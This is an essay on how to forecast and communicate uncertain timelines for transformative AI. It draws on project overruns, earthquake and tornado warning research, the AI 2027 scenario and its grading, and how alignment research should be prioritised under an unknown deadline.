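In the 1990s the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure to finish an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. The ranges were too narrow mainly on the late side, since hardly anyone was surprised by finishing early.

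Large organisations make the same mistake. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies major projects, and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in twenty countries. Nine in ten cost more than planned, and railways went over by 45% on average. Flyvbjerg later found that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds met both their budget and their schedule. Part of the reason is that promoters give low estimates to help their projects win approval. A forecaster with no project to sell has less reason to be optimistic, but AI companies raise money on the promise of early results.

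The best-known evidence on forecasts of world events comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about 27% of the events they called certain failed to happen. Most of these forecasts looked only a few years ahead. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the questions where specialists had no advantage.

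So expertise is worth something on some long-range questions, and no one yet knows which kind transformative AI is.

### The Parkfield earthquake

Seismologists once seemed to have a much better basis for predicting a date than anyone has for AI. The San Andreas Fault had produced earthquakes of about magnitude 6 near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985 researchers at the US Geological Survey forecast the next one for about 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come before 1993, but it didn't come until September 2004.

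The gaps were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, which is not very regular. The researchers treated the 1934 earthquake as having come about ten years early. The others fit a steady rhythm well, which gave a narrow forecast. If the researchers had used all five gaps and a standard formula for small samples, their 95% range would have run from almost immediately after the 1966 earthquake until about 2010, which includes the true date.

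Their 95% forecast assumed that the fault produced earthquakes at regular intervals, and it left out the chance that this was wrong. If they had given the assumption a 70% chance of being right, and an earthquake by 1993 a 40% chance if it was wrong, their forecast would have been 78.5%. The delay would then have been a mild surprise.

The Parkfield earthquake forecast is famous partly because it failed, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail. But it shows that six similar past earthquakes were too few to justify a range of only a few years, and transformative AI has no past events of its kind to forecast from.

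### How AI forecasts have moved

AI forecasters have changed their minds in both directions. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 a few years ago, 2028 when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and 2030 in the curve that Ord discussed in March 2026. By April he had moved about a year and a half earlier again. (The first of these medians was for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, and his thresholds since then have varied, so the moves are approximate.)

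Many others changed their views when he did. Wiblin says he recorded a video around the start of 2026 to explain why so many experts expected AI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view within two months.

Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved towards earlier dates. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces a graph of Metaculus forecasts in which, over five years, the average wait for general AI fell from about fifty years to about five, so the expected date moved about forty years earlier. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers, the expected wait fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

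Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts on average gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Two companies announced results at that level in July 2025. The institute reported in 2026 that the median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

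A revision does not prove that the earlier forecast was bad. If a forecaster reacts correctly to evidence, there is a limit to how much she should expect to move. Take her probability for some event, and square every change she makes until the outcome is known. On average, those squares should add up to:

p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability she started with. Greenblatt's April revision for 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%, used up only about a sixth of this allowance. But someone who goes from 20% to 60% after one conversation and back to 20% after the next has already used twice the allowance. If she does this often, she is reacting to noise, and a figure somewhere in between would serve her better.

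She also shouldn't extend the trend in other people's revisions. If she expects to have an earlier date next year, she already has a reason to adopt it today. Anyone who assumed that forecast dates would keep getting earlier was wrong for much of 2025.

### Which way the unknown unknowns push

Unforeseen obstacles delay AI and unforeseen ideas bring it forward, but these effects do not simply cancel out. If a forecaster's median is three years away, an idea can bring the event forward by three years at most, while an obstacle can delay it by thirty. If her median is fifty years away, an idea can bring it forward by decades. So allowing for unknown unknowns tends to move a very early forecast later and may well move a very late one earlier. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 2% chance of AI by 2030, she is 60% confident in the model, and she would put the chance at 20% if the model were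 wrong. She should then raise her estimate from 2% to about 9%.

Ord gave Wiblin several reasons to expect delays. AI has repeatedly gone from failing a test to mastering it, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Some of the recent growth in computing power came from switching existing chip production to AI, which companies cannot do indefinitely. An AI learning to run a café by trial and error would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

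Obstacles that Ord can name are known risks, but they are also evidence about what else may be missing. If the builders of a forecasting model keep finding delays they had overlooked, or keep being surprised by how well a new training method works, they have probably missed more of the same kind. A useful record would list every important factor a forecasting group left out and whether it moved the date earlier or later. A long enough list would show whether the group's omissions usually make its dates too early or too late.

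Projects nearly always finish late, which suggests later dates for AI, but AI has beaten many forecasts of its test scores, which suggests earlier ones. One explanation is that a test measures a single, well-defined skill, whereas transforming the world is like finishing a large project, which can't end before its slowest part does. If so, forecasters could predict the next benchmark result too late and the final event too early. But people who expected AI only in the second half of the century mostly doubted that the methods of the time could produce it. They had no detailed project plan to overrun, and AI's test results are strong evidence against their doubt.

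### What disagreement between experts implies

Ord's main argument for a wide range, which does not depend on any model, is that intelligent, well-informed people disagree about the date by decades. He argues in his Forethought essay that to hold a narrow forecast, you would have to think the people who disagree with you are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do. If they are your equals, they should see things more clearly half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

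In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI comparable to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Erdil's median for the automation of all remote work is 2045. Suppose someone like Amodei puts the chance by 2030 at 95%, but thinks there is a one in four chance that people like Erdil are right and the true figure is 10%. He should then lower his estimate to 74%. This is the same formula used for model doubt, with the estimate for the case where he is wrong taken from other experts.

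Ord says you could do a lot worse than to mix the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. But the median of a mixture can be misleading when the forecasts are far apart. Suppose one expert has a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2028 to 2036, while another has a median of 2050 and an interval from 2040 to 2070. An equal mixture has a median of about 2038. Yet it has only about a 5% chance of arrival between 2036 and 2040, so a planner who aimed for 2038 would be preparing for a date that both experts think is unlikely.

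Equal weights are also only a starting point. On the Olympiad question, experts gave the true outcome 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then have trusted the experts about four times as much, at least on questions of that kind. One result proves little, but a planner who still gave everyone equal weight after twenty such results would be ignoring evidence.

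Agreement among experts would be weak evidence that they were right, because they read one another's work and use the same graphs. A mixture of their forecasts covers only what at least one of them has thought of. If they have all overlooked the same obstacle, the true uncertainty is wider than their disagreement.

### A dispute over a confident early forecast

In mid-2025 the alignment researcher Abram Demski thought there was around a 50% chance that AI able to keep improving itself without limit would exist by 2029. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a long written exchange between the two, his colleague Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pressed him on what could justify such confidence. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would produce general intelligence by 2030.

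He reasoned that general intelligence probably requires several new algorithmic ideas, and that there is no strong evidence that people have found most of them. Today's systems perform well largely because they have absorbed what humans have written, so their performance is weak evidence of whether they could make discoveries of their own. He thought people should therefore regard themselves as fairly uninformed about the date and spread their forecasts over a long period.

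Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence if the systems were learning from human data, and Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had put it. He then made a better argument, that when an old method stopped producing gains, companies had found new ones, first by training AI to hold conversations and then by training it to reason through problems whose answers a computer could check.

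An onlooker argued that if Benson-Tilsen kept naming weaknesses in current AI and Demski kept suggesting ways around them, Demski should, after a few rounds, expect weaknesses that nobody had named. Demski answered that researchers who fail to make AI more capable can try again as often as they like, so they don't need to foresee every obstacle. Demski added that they need to remove only enough obstacles themselves for AI to speed up the rest of the work.

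The first answer shows that unforeseen obstacles may not stop AI for good, but the dispute was about time, and each new attempt takes time. The second answer is stronger, provided that AI first gains the abilities that research needs. Benson-Tilsen doubted this. He thought the important ideas are rare, and that ten times as many hours would not produce them ten times as fast.

They also disagreed about the shape of the curve. Demski expected the chance per year to fall sharply after about 2030, because companies could not keep multiplying their spending on computing power. Benson-Tilsen asked why the probability should not be spread smoothly, since AI might need any amount of further work. Demski replied that the money would run out at a particular time even if the amount of work needed was uncertain. If he is right, the curve should be wide but lopsided, with a hump in the next few years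 and a long, low tail. Stretching the curve evenly would put too much probability in the middle.

Demski thought his forecast would come true only if one or two more big changes in training produced AI assistants capable of major innovation, or if larger models alone did so before the money ran out around 2028. He wasn't sure how plausible this was, and he lowered his figure from 50% to about 30%. His median also moved from decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen to less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo, and swings that large are a good reason for one person to hold a wide forecast.

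By July 2026, an AI had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody knew were related. Ord told Wiblin that he was impressed, though he thought AI had not yet shown that it could choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics. The result makes it harder to claim that these systems only repeat what is in their textbooks. It does not settle Benson-Tilsen's predictions that, within a few years, AI probably would not invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on its own, or match 2025 models using 1/300 of the data.

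Benson-Tilsen cares about this question because it affects which plans people work on. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argued that people should work on plans for AI arriving in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten. His argument does not require a forecast as low as 4%, since even Demski originally put half the probability after 2029.

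### Why a wide range is also a claim

The weakest step in Benson-Tilsen's argument is the last one, from being uninformed to expecting AI late. Suppose someone knows only that the event will come between 1 and 100 years from now. If she treats every year as equally likely, there is a 3% chance that it comes within four years, and the median is about fifty years away. If she instead spreads her probability evenly over proportional increases in time, so that 1 to 10 years is as likely as 10 to 100, the chance within four years is 30% and the median is ten years away. Both forecasts are consistent with knowing only the range, but they would lead to very different plans.

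So not knowing the date does not by itself support late dates or early ones. The first method suits an event that is equally likely in any year, such as an asteroid strike. The second suits a technology whose difficulty is uncertain by several powers of ten, which is how Cotton-Barratt treated the safety problem in 2015. The second seems closer to the truth for transformative AI, because companies are trying hard to build it and their systems can already do much of what people once expected only from general intelligence.

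A forecast can also be so wide that it never looks wrong but is of little use. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a way to separate calibration, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, from the ability to tell one case from another. In a town where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. Someone who gives the same very wide range for AI, whatever the latest systems can do, has the same fault.

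Vague words lose information in a similar way. *Value of precision* describes how President Kennedy's military chiefs answered when he asked about the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told him in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The study concludes that the evidence justifies explicit probabilities even on subjects as complicated as world politics. A minister who hears that experts have "no idea" when AI will come has the same problem as Kennedy, because she needs to know whether the chance within her term is 3% or 30%.

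The width of a reasonable forecast should therefore come from specific doubts, and the forecaster should be able to name the evidence that would narrow it. For example, if AI could already run messy projects for months without help, the forecast should give much less probability to late dates. If companies had to stop increasing their computing power and progress on research tasks slowed, it should give less probability to the next few years.

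### How much the width changes a plan

Suppose a planner starts with Kokotajlo's March forecast for the four presidential periods (28%, 35%, 13% and 24%) but thinks it allows too little for unknown unknowns. She gives it a weight of 60% and gives the other 40% to a forecast of 10%, 16%, 10% and 64%. Her combined forecast is about 21%, 27%, 12% and 40%.

In the model with square-root returns and equal leverage, switching from Kokotajlo's forecast to the wider one lowers the best share of effort for the current term from 28.5% to about 15% and raises the share for all later terms from 21% to 55%. But if she used the best split for one forecast and the other was right, she would lose only about 6% of what the best split achieves. Putting everything into the next term would lose a third on Kokotajlo's forecast and about half on the wider one.

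The wider forecast makes early work harder to justify over late work. With equal leverage and linear returns, work aimed at the current term would have to keep 74% of its value at later dates, rather than 61% under the narrower forecast.

When she widens her forecast, most of the probability she shifts goes to dates after January 2037. Since much of the work for those dates can wait, the wider forecast mainly strengthens the case for starting the slowest projects now. It gives her no reason to ignore the next few years, because even with a generous allowance for error, the event still has a one in five chance of coming before the current term ends.

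## What is lost when plans rest on one named date

A forecaster can consider a wide range of dates plausible while everyone else remembers a single year. If that year passes without the event, people may stop listening to her. Governments may have prepared for the wrong event, and some people may have made personal choices they cannot reverse. But if she refuses to name a date, an official who hears only that the timing is uncertain may do nothing until it is too late.

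### How AI 2027 got its year

AI 2027, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario with a date in its title. It tells a month-by-month story in which a company automates its programmers early in 2027 and builds superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) by the end of that year. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

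In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo changed his mind when the draft was nearly finished, and moving every event by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team wanted the scenario to represent one person's view because they thought that would work better than design by committee. The other authors found 2027 plausible enough to put their names to the scenario.

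Many readers took the scenario as a firm prediction. Ord complains that a vast number of people heard about it and that many media outlets reported it that way. In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a post on how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". But the scenario also reached people whom a table of percentiles might not have. Within two months of publication, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

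In a comment on Ord's Forethought essay, one reader called AI 2027's choice of year a bit disingenuous and imprudent. He thought that if 2027 passed without incident, many people would dismiss the authors as tech enthusiasts who are always wrong, and would miss the point of the warning. He would have chosen a year between 2028 and 2030. An AI 2027 co-author replied that the most likely year is a fair choice if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. He conceded that a date between Kokotajlo's median and his own would also have been reasonable.

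Another defender compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone who expects a job to take six months may list steps that add up to only four, because the other two months are for delays she can't name in advance. The four-month list is more useful to colleagues who want to check her reasoning. He added that it could be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

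A story has to give its events an order and a pace, and Lifland acknowledges that each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. But the same story could have had a title without a year, and the title is all that many people will remember. One critic wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* after imagining himself gloating at Christmas that year.

### How the scenario has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the speed, the same progress takes about 32 months, which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the takeoff between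 mid-2028 and mid-2030. They have since moved their own forecasts slightly earlier again.

Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than June. AI was speeding up research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because the authors had overestimated the speed-up at the start. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate a lead of at most two months.

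The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75%. They also scored their own predictions, although they published them with the results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

Some officials dismissed predictions of imminent AGI before 2027 arrived. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people who expected a bigger advance, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, declared that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models were bunching together instead of one pulling away. The scenario's authors later found that Sacks was right about the bunching. But a close race is weak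 evidence of when AI will reach a given level, and one model launch could not disprove a forecast for 2027, let alone one with a median of 2028 or 2031.

A later year in the title would probably not have prevented those remarks, since the officials were reacting to a product rather than a missed date. The scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo, has also kept some influence so far. According to AI Futures Project, he testified on 30 September 2026 to the US Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management. Keeping that influence will be harder if 2027 ends without the events in the story.

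When a forecaster names a date and it passes without the event, he can lose more trust than he should if listeners thought he was more confident than he was. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a 40% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2027 and the other gives 5%. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the first forecaster's share of her trust should fall from 50% to 39% (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.95)). If she thought he had given 95%, his share would fall to 5%, and most of that loss would come from her misunderstanding of the forecast.

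### Whether people ignore the next warning

People who worry about named dates often mention the boy who cried wolf, whose false alarms led others to ignore a real one. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good way to test whether this happens, because about three quarters are false alarms and the rate varies by area.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

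For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events, usually within a month, and asked what they had done. In counties where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. But people did not seem to know the ratio. Nearly two thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had ratios above 50%, and their ratings did not predict what they did. Something else about those counties may therefore explain part of the result. Only 11% of the people sampled responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

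A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. People mostly felt relief after a false alarm, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, though 44% said it would make them more critical. The responses were self-reported, and false alarms were so common in most counties that a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

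Missed events also damage trust. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes an online experiment in which people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whatever the forecast, because they had stopped believing predictions of a safe season. Real disasters show a similar asymmetry. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although no major eruption followed, while the failure to warn people near Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia brought lasting criticism.

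A warning system can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. If acting on a warning costs C and prevents a loss of L, acting pays when the probability of the event is above:

C / L

If a derailment costs 50 times as much as stopping a train, the railway should stop the train whenever the chance of a damaging earthquake is above 2%, even though up to 49 in 50 stops will be unnecessary. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* concludes that every user of an earthquake warning system has to tolerate some false alerts, because the system is only worth using if a missed alert costs more than a false one.

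These results apply only partly to AI. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, while strict AI rules could cost companies billions, so a false alarm about AI would cause more resentment. Tornadoes also keep striking, which reminds people why the warnings exist. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, and until then forecasters can earn trust only through smaller predictions like the ones Lifland and Kokotajlo graded. And few people have a financial interest in discrediting a tornado forecaster. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be stronger for AI than for tornadoes, but the tornado studies don't support assuming that one missed date would end all trust.

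A forecaster still has to weigh that risk against the benefit of a vivid warning. Suppose 30 officials in a hundred prepare in time if the warning names a year, and 20 do if it gives a range. If AI comes later than the named year, only 15 are still willing to act after the missed date, compared with 20 who were given a range. Naming the year therefore gains 10 officials if AI comes early and loses 5 if it comes late, so it is better if the chance of early arrival is above one third (5 ÷ 15). If effort does twice as much good when AI comes early, that threshold falls to one fifth. Kokotajlo's 28% for the current presidential term lies between the two thresholds. The numbers of officials are invented and nobody has measured the real ones, so people who disagree about how much more good effort does when AI comes early will also disagree about whether to name a year.

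### Preparing for the wrong earthquake

Japan spent decades preparing for one particular earthquake. In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake could strike the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo, at any time. The fault under Suruga Bay had last broken in 1854, and an earthquake in 1944 had released the strain only on the neighbouring section. In 1978 parliament passed a law that assumed scientists would predict this earthquake. If instruments around the bay detected unusual movement, a panel of seismologists would meet and the prime minister would issue a warning. Trains would then stop and schools would close.

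The deadliest earthquakes struck elsewhere, without a warning of that kind. In January 1995 more than 6,400 people died in and around Kobe, where many residents had believed that large earthquakes happened in other parts of the country. Only about 3% of property in the area had earthquake insurance, compared with 16% in Tokyo. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami off the Tohoku coast left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. Government scientists had given a 99% chance of an earthquake off that coast within thirty years, but they expected a magnitude of about 7.5. The earthquake was magnitude 9.0 and released nearly 180 times as much energy as they expected.

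A month later the seismologist Robert Geller pointed out in *Nature* that every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck an area the official hazard map showed as relatively low risk. He called on the government to abandon the Tokai prediction system and tell the public plainly that it could not predict earthquakes. In 2017, when the Tokai earthquake had still not happened, the government accepted that it could not rely on such predictions.

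The Tokai plan can't fairly be blamed for all the deaths in Kobe. Most of the victims died in collapsed buildings, many of them old wooden houses, and the plan did not prevent Kobe from reinforcing them. Some of the preparation around Tokai may also have helped when a smaller earthquake struck Suruga Bay in 2009 and killed one person.

The plan failed where it depended on the expected earthquake happening in the expected place, with a warning beforehand. A reinforced house protects people whichever fault moves, but a procedure for stopping trains after a prediction is useless if nobody makes one. Plans for AI in 2027 can have the same weakness if they assume a particular leading company, a particular president and systems like today's. If the event comes eight years later, all three assumptions may be wrong.

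### Personal bets

Some people have already changed their lives because of a forecast. In August 2025 *Forbes* reported that Alice Blair, who started at MIT in 2023, had left because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research. The same month Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar answer. He said he expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on the money.

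These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted how many people have done the same. The students' choices are also less extreme than they sound, because both took jobs in a field where two years of experience will still be useful if AI comes in 2040, and a student who takes a leave of absence can often return. Someone who drops out without a job, or who lets the right to return expire, is making a much riskier bet on the date.

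Retirement saving is easier to resume, but delay is expensive. Suppose someone plans to save $5,000 a year from the age of 30 until she is 65 and earns 5% a year after inflation. If she skips the first five years, she will have about 26% less at 65. She could still catch up by saving about $6,800 a year for the other thirty years, but someone who expected the world to end and finds at 60 that it hasn't has little time to do so. Having children can be even harder to postpone.

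A reader of the LessWrong post on survival-weighted planning argued that people should still have children, and quoted a recollection by the physicist Richard Feynman. After helping to build the atomic bomb, Feynman sat in a New York restaurant and thought about how far the damage from a Hiroshima-sized bomb would reach. When he saw people building a bridge or a new road, he thought they were crazy because the work was useless. Almost forty years later, he wrote that he had been wrong and was glad other people had had the sense to go ahead.

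The world's survival does not show that his fear was foolish, since nobody would have written that passage after a nuclear war. His mistake was to conclude from a serious danger that building was pointless. A bridge is useful from the day it opens. With a 5% chance each year of being destroyed by war, a bridge built to last sixty years would still carry traffic for about eighteen years on average. At 20% a year, the average would be only four years, and the money might be better spent elsewhere.

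The same reasoning applies to personal plans. A friendship or a garden gives pleasure straight away, so even a high chance of early AI is a weak reason to give it up. A long training course that is useful only once it is finished is more vulnerable. If there is a 20% chance each year that AI will make the qualification worthless, a four-year course has about a 41% chance of still being useful at the end (0.8⁴). If the yearly chance is 5%, that rises to about 81%. A student who has heard only that AI is coming in 2027 can't work this out, because a single date doesn't give a probability for each year.

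### How to tell people about a range

Japan now gives the public a different kind of earthquake warning. In August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in the southwest, the meteorological agency announced that the chance of a huge earthquake in the following week was several times higher than usual, though still about one in several hundred. It asked people to check their supplies and escape routes and otherwise carry on as normal. The agency had not predicted that a huge earthquake would happen, and none did that week.

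Some evidence suggests that people respond better to warnings that give a probability. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment on how false alarms affect people's willingness to take precautions. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before cold nights, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Making false alarms slightly less frequent did not significantly improve their decisions, but adding the probability of freezing did, and it also made them more willing to follow the advice. According to the study of eruption forecasts, people are most likely to stop complying when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing.

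Scientists often stay silent until the evidence is strong, which Ord thinks is the wrong norm when the stakes are so high. A reader commenting on his essay asked what to tell friends who don't think in probabilities. The reader had told people that AI could well arrive between 2030 and 2040, but they seemed to find this hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" an arrival before 2030 and consider one likely by 2040.

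His sentence is short and mentions both early and late dates, but "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 40%. That phrase fits Ord's forecast of roughly a one in ten chance by about 2029 better than Kokotajlo's of nearly even odds by 2030. The second half would also mislead anyone who counts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel among the leading forecasters, because the panel's median is well after 2040. It would take only a little longer to say "There may be a one in ten chance by 2030, and some experts think it is closer to one in two."

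Another reader proposed giving three numbers: the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. American universities publish a similar range for the middle half of their students' admission test scores, and applicants seem to understand it. The person who had asked the question replied that three numbers would confuse more than nine in ten of his friends. The numbers may be easier to follow as chances than as percentiles. For example, the Metaculus forecast for general AI gives a one in four chance by March 2028, an even chance by November 2030 and a three in four chance by October 2036. People should also know that the event is as likely to happen outside the period between the first and last dates as within it.

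A forecaster can prepare people for a year in which AI doesn't arrive by telling them in advance what that would mean. In March, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI arriving at 28% for the current presidential term and 35% for the next. If the current term ends without AI, the chance for the next term rises to about 49% (0.35 ÷ 0.72). Someone who had heard these figures beforehand would know that AI was more likely not to arrive in 2027, and that its absence would be a poor reason to stop preparing.

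If a warning turns out to be wrong, the forecaster should say so and explain what she has changed. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism and build trust in the message and its source. A public record of earlier forecasts helps, because people can check whether she gave the odds she claims she gave.

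## Choosing alignment research when the deadline is unknown

A researcher who has heard an honest range of dates still has to decide what to work on. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, and it has to succeed before those systems become too powerful to correct. The work can take anywhere from months to decades, depending largely on how much of it people can do at the same time.

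### Work that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares distinguished parallel from serial work in *A note about differential technological development*. Parallel work, such as observing how current models behave, goes faster when more people do it. Serial work has to happen in order, because each step needs an idea from the step before. Soares doubts that anyone could produce something like general relativity without letting a researcher withdraw for a handful of years to rethink the subject. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who were trained in the old concepts but are young enough to replace those concepts.

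He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split among 180 people and finished in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years. The whole job then takes 25 years, whether the field employs 200 people or 2,000. If AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

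In this example the parallel work could start in year 20 and still finish on time, while any delay to the serial work delays everything. But if AI comes within 25 years, the serial work won't be finished either way.

A reader objected that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to speed up, as wartime progress shows. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that thousands of engineers can help once someone works out how to do it in principle.

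Extra people can also help with serial work when nobody knows which approach is right. If ten people pursue independent ideas that each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, though none of them finishes any sooner. A forum thread, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, collects suggestions for improving on this.

Building AI may have serial steps too. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that many of the missing insights depend on earlier ones. If so, extra money will speed up AI less than its builders hope, and long alignment projects have more time.

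### How long different projects take

The table gives rough lead times for five kinds of work and the chance that each finishes before AI arrives. The chances come from smooth curves drawn through the figures that Ord and Kokotajlo gave in March 2026. The two used different thresholds for AI's arrival.

| Kind of work | Lead time | Finished in time, Ord | Finished in time, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
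| Applying existing techniques to current models | 18 months | 97% | 85% |
| New methods of training AI or of reading its internal workings (interpretability) | 3 years | 90% | 69% |
| Training new researchers | 5 years | 79% | 45% |
| Foundational theory | 10 years | 57% | 26% |
| Raising human intelligence | 30 years | 29% | Under 10% |

The lead times for new methods and for theory are assumptions. Raising human intelligence, a serial line of work in Soares's example, takes far longer than ten years. The figure for it comes from a reader of his post, who thought there could be highly enhanced adults in about 30 years. The work is serial because adding more people does not shorten a pregnancy.

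The lead times for existing techniques and for training come from *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best idea available at any given time would take about 18 months. (He suspected that six months would be enough, but allowed for the usual overruns.) If AI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should build up their understanding and look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. For recruitment the cut-off is about five years, because a brilliant newcomer may need three to five years of study before making important progress.

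A reader asked Wentworth whether he would care about the date if deployment took five years instead of 18 months. He said he would care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100. So by his rule, a date matters when it has a real chance of falling within the lead time. For a 30-year project, the difference between 10 years and 100 decides whether it is worth starting.

In 2022 most forecasters were very confident that AI would not arrive within 18 months. Kokotajlo's March curve gave AI about a 15% chance of arriving within that time, so by Wentworth's rule the date now matters even for the quickest work.

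Daniel Paleka gave a different reason why the date matters. If AI comes within ten years, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's in design, so present interpretability methods are more likely to work on them. Wentworth agreed that the design was highly relevant but said people should investigate it directly rather than argue about dates. That is good advice, though the date is still evidence about the design. As Adam Jermyn replied, if humanity lost the ability to make chips, AI would come later, and researchers would have time to invent a different kind of AI.

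Wentworth also doubted that theory must take decades to become useful. He expects the progress that matters to come from solving problems that block many different approaches, since each solution would immediately help several of them. His own work on abstraction began with the theory of agents and turned out to be potentially relevant to interpretability. A funder can test for this by asking a theorist what would be useful if the project stopped after three years.

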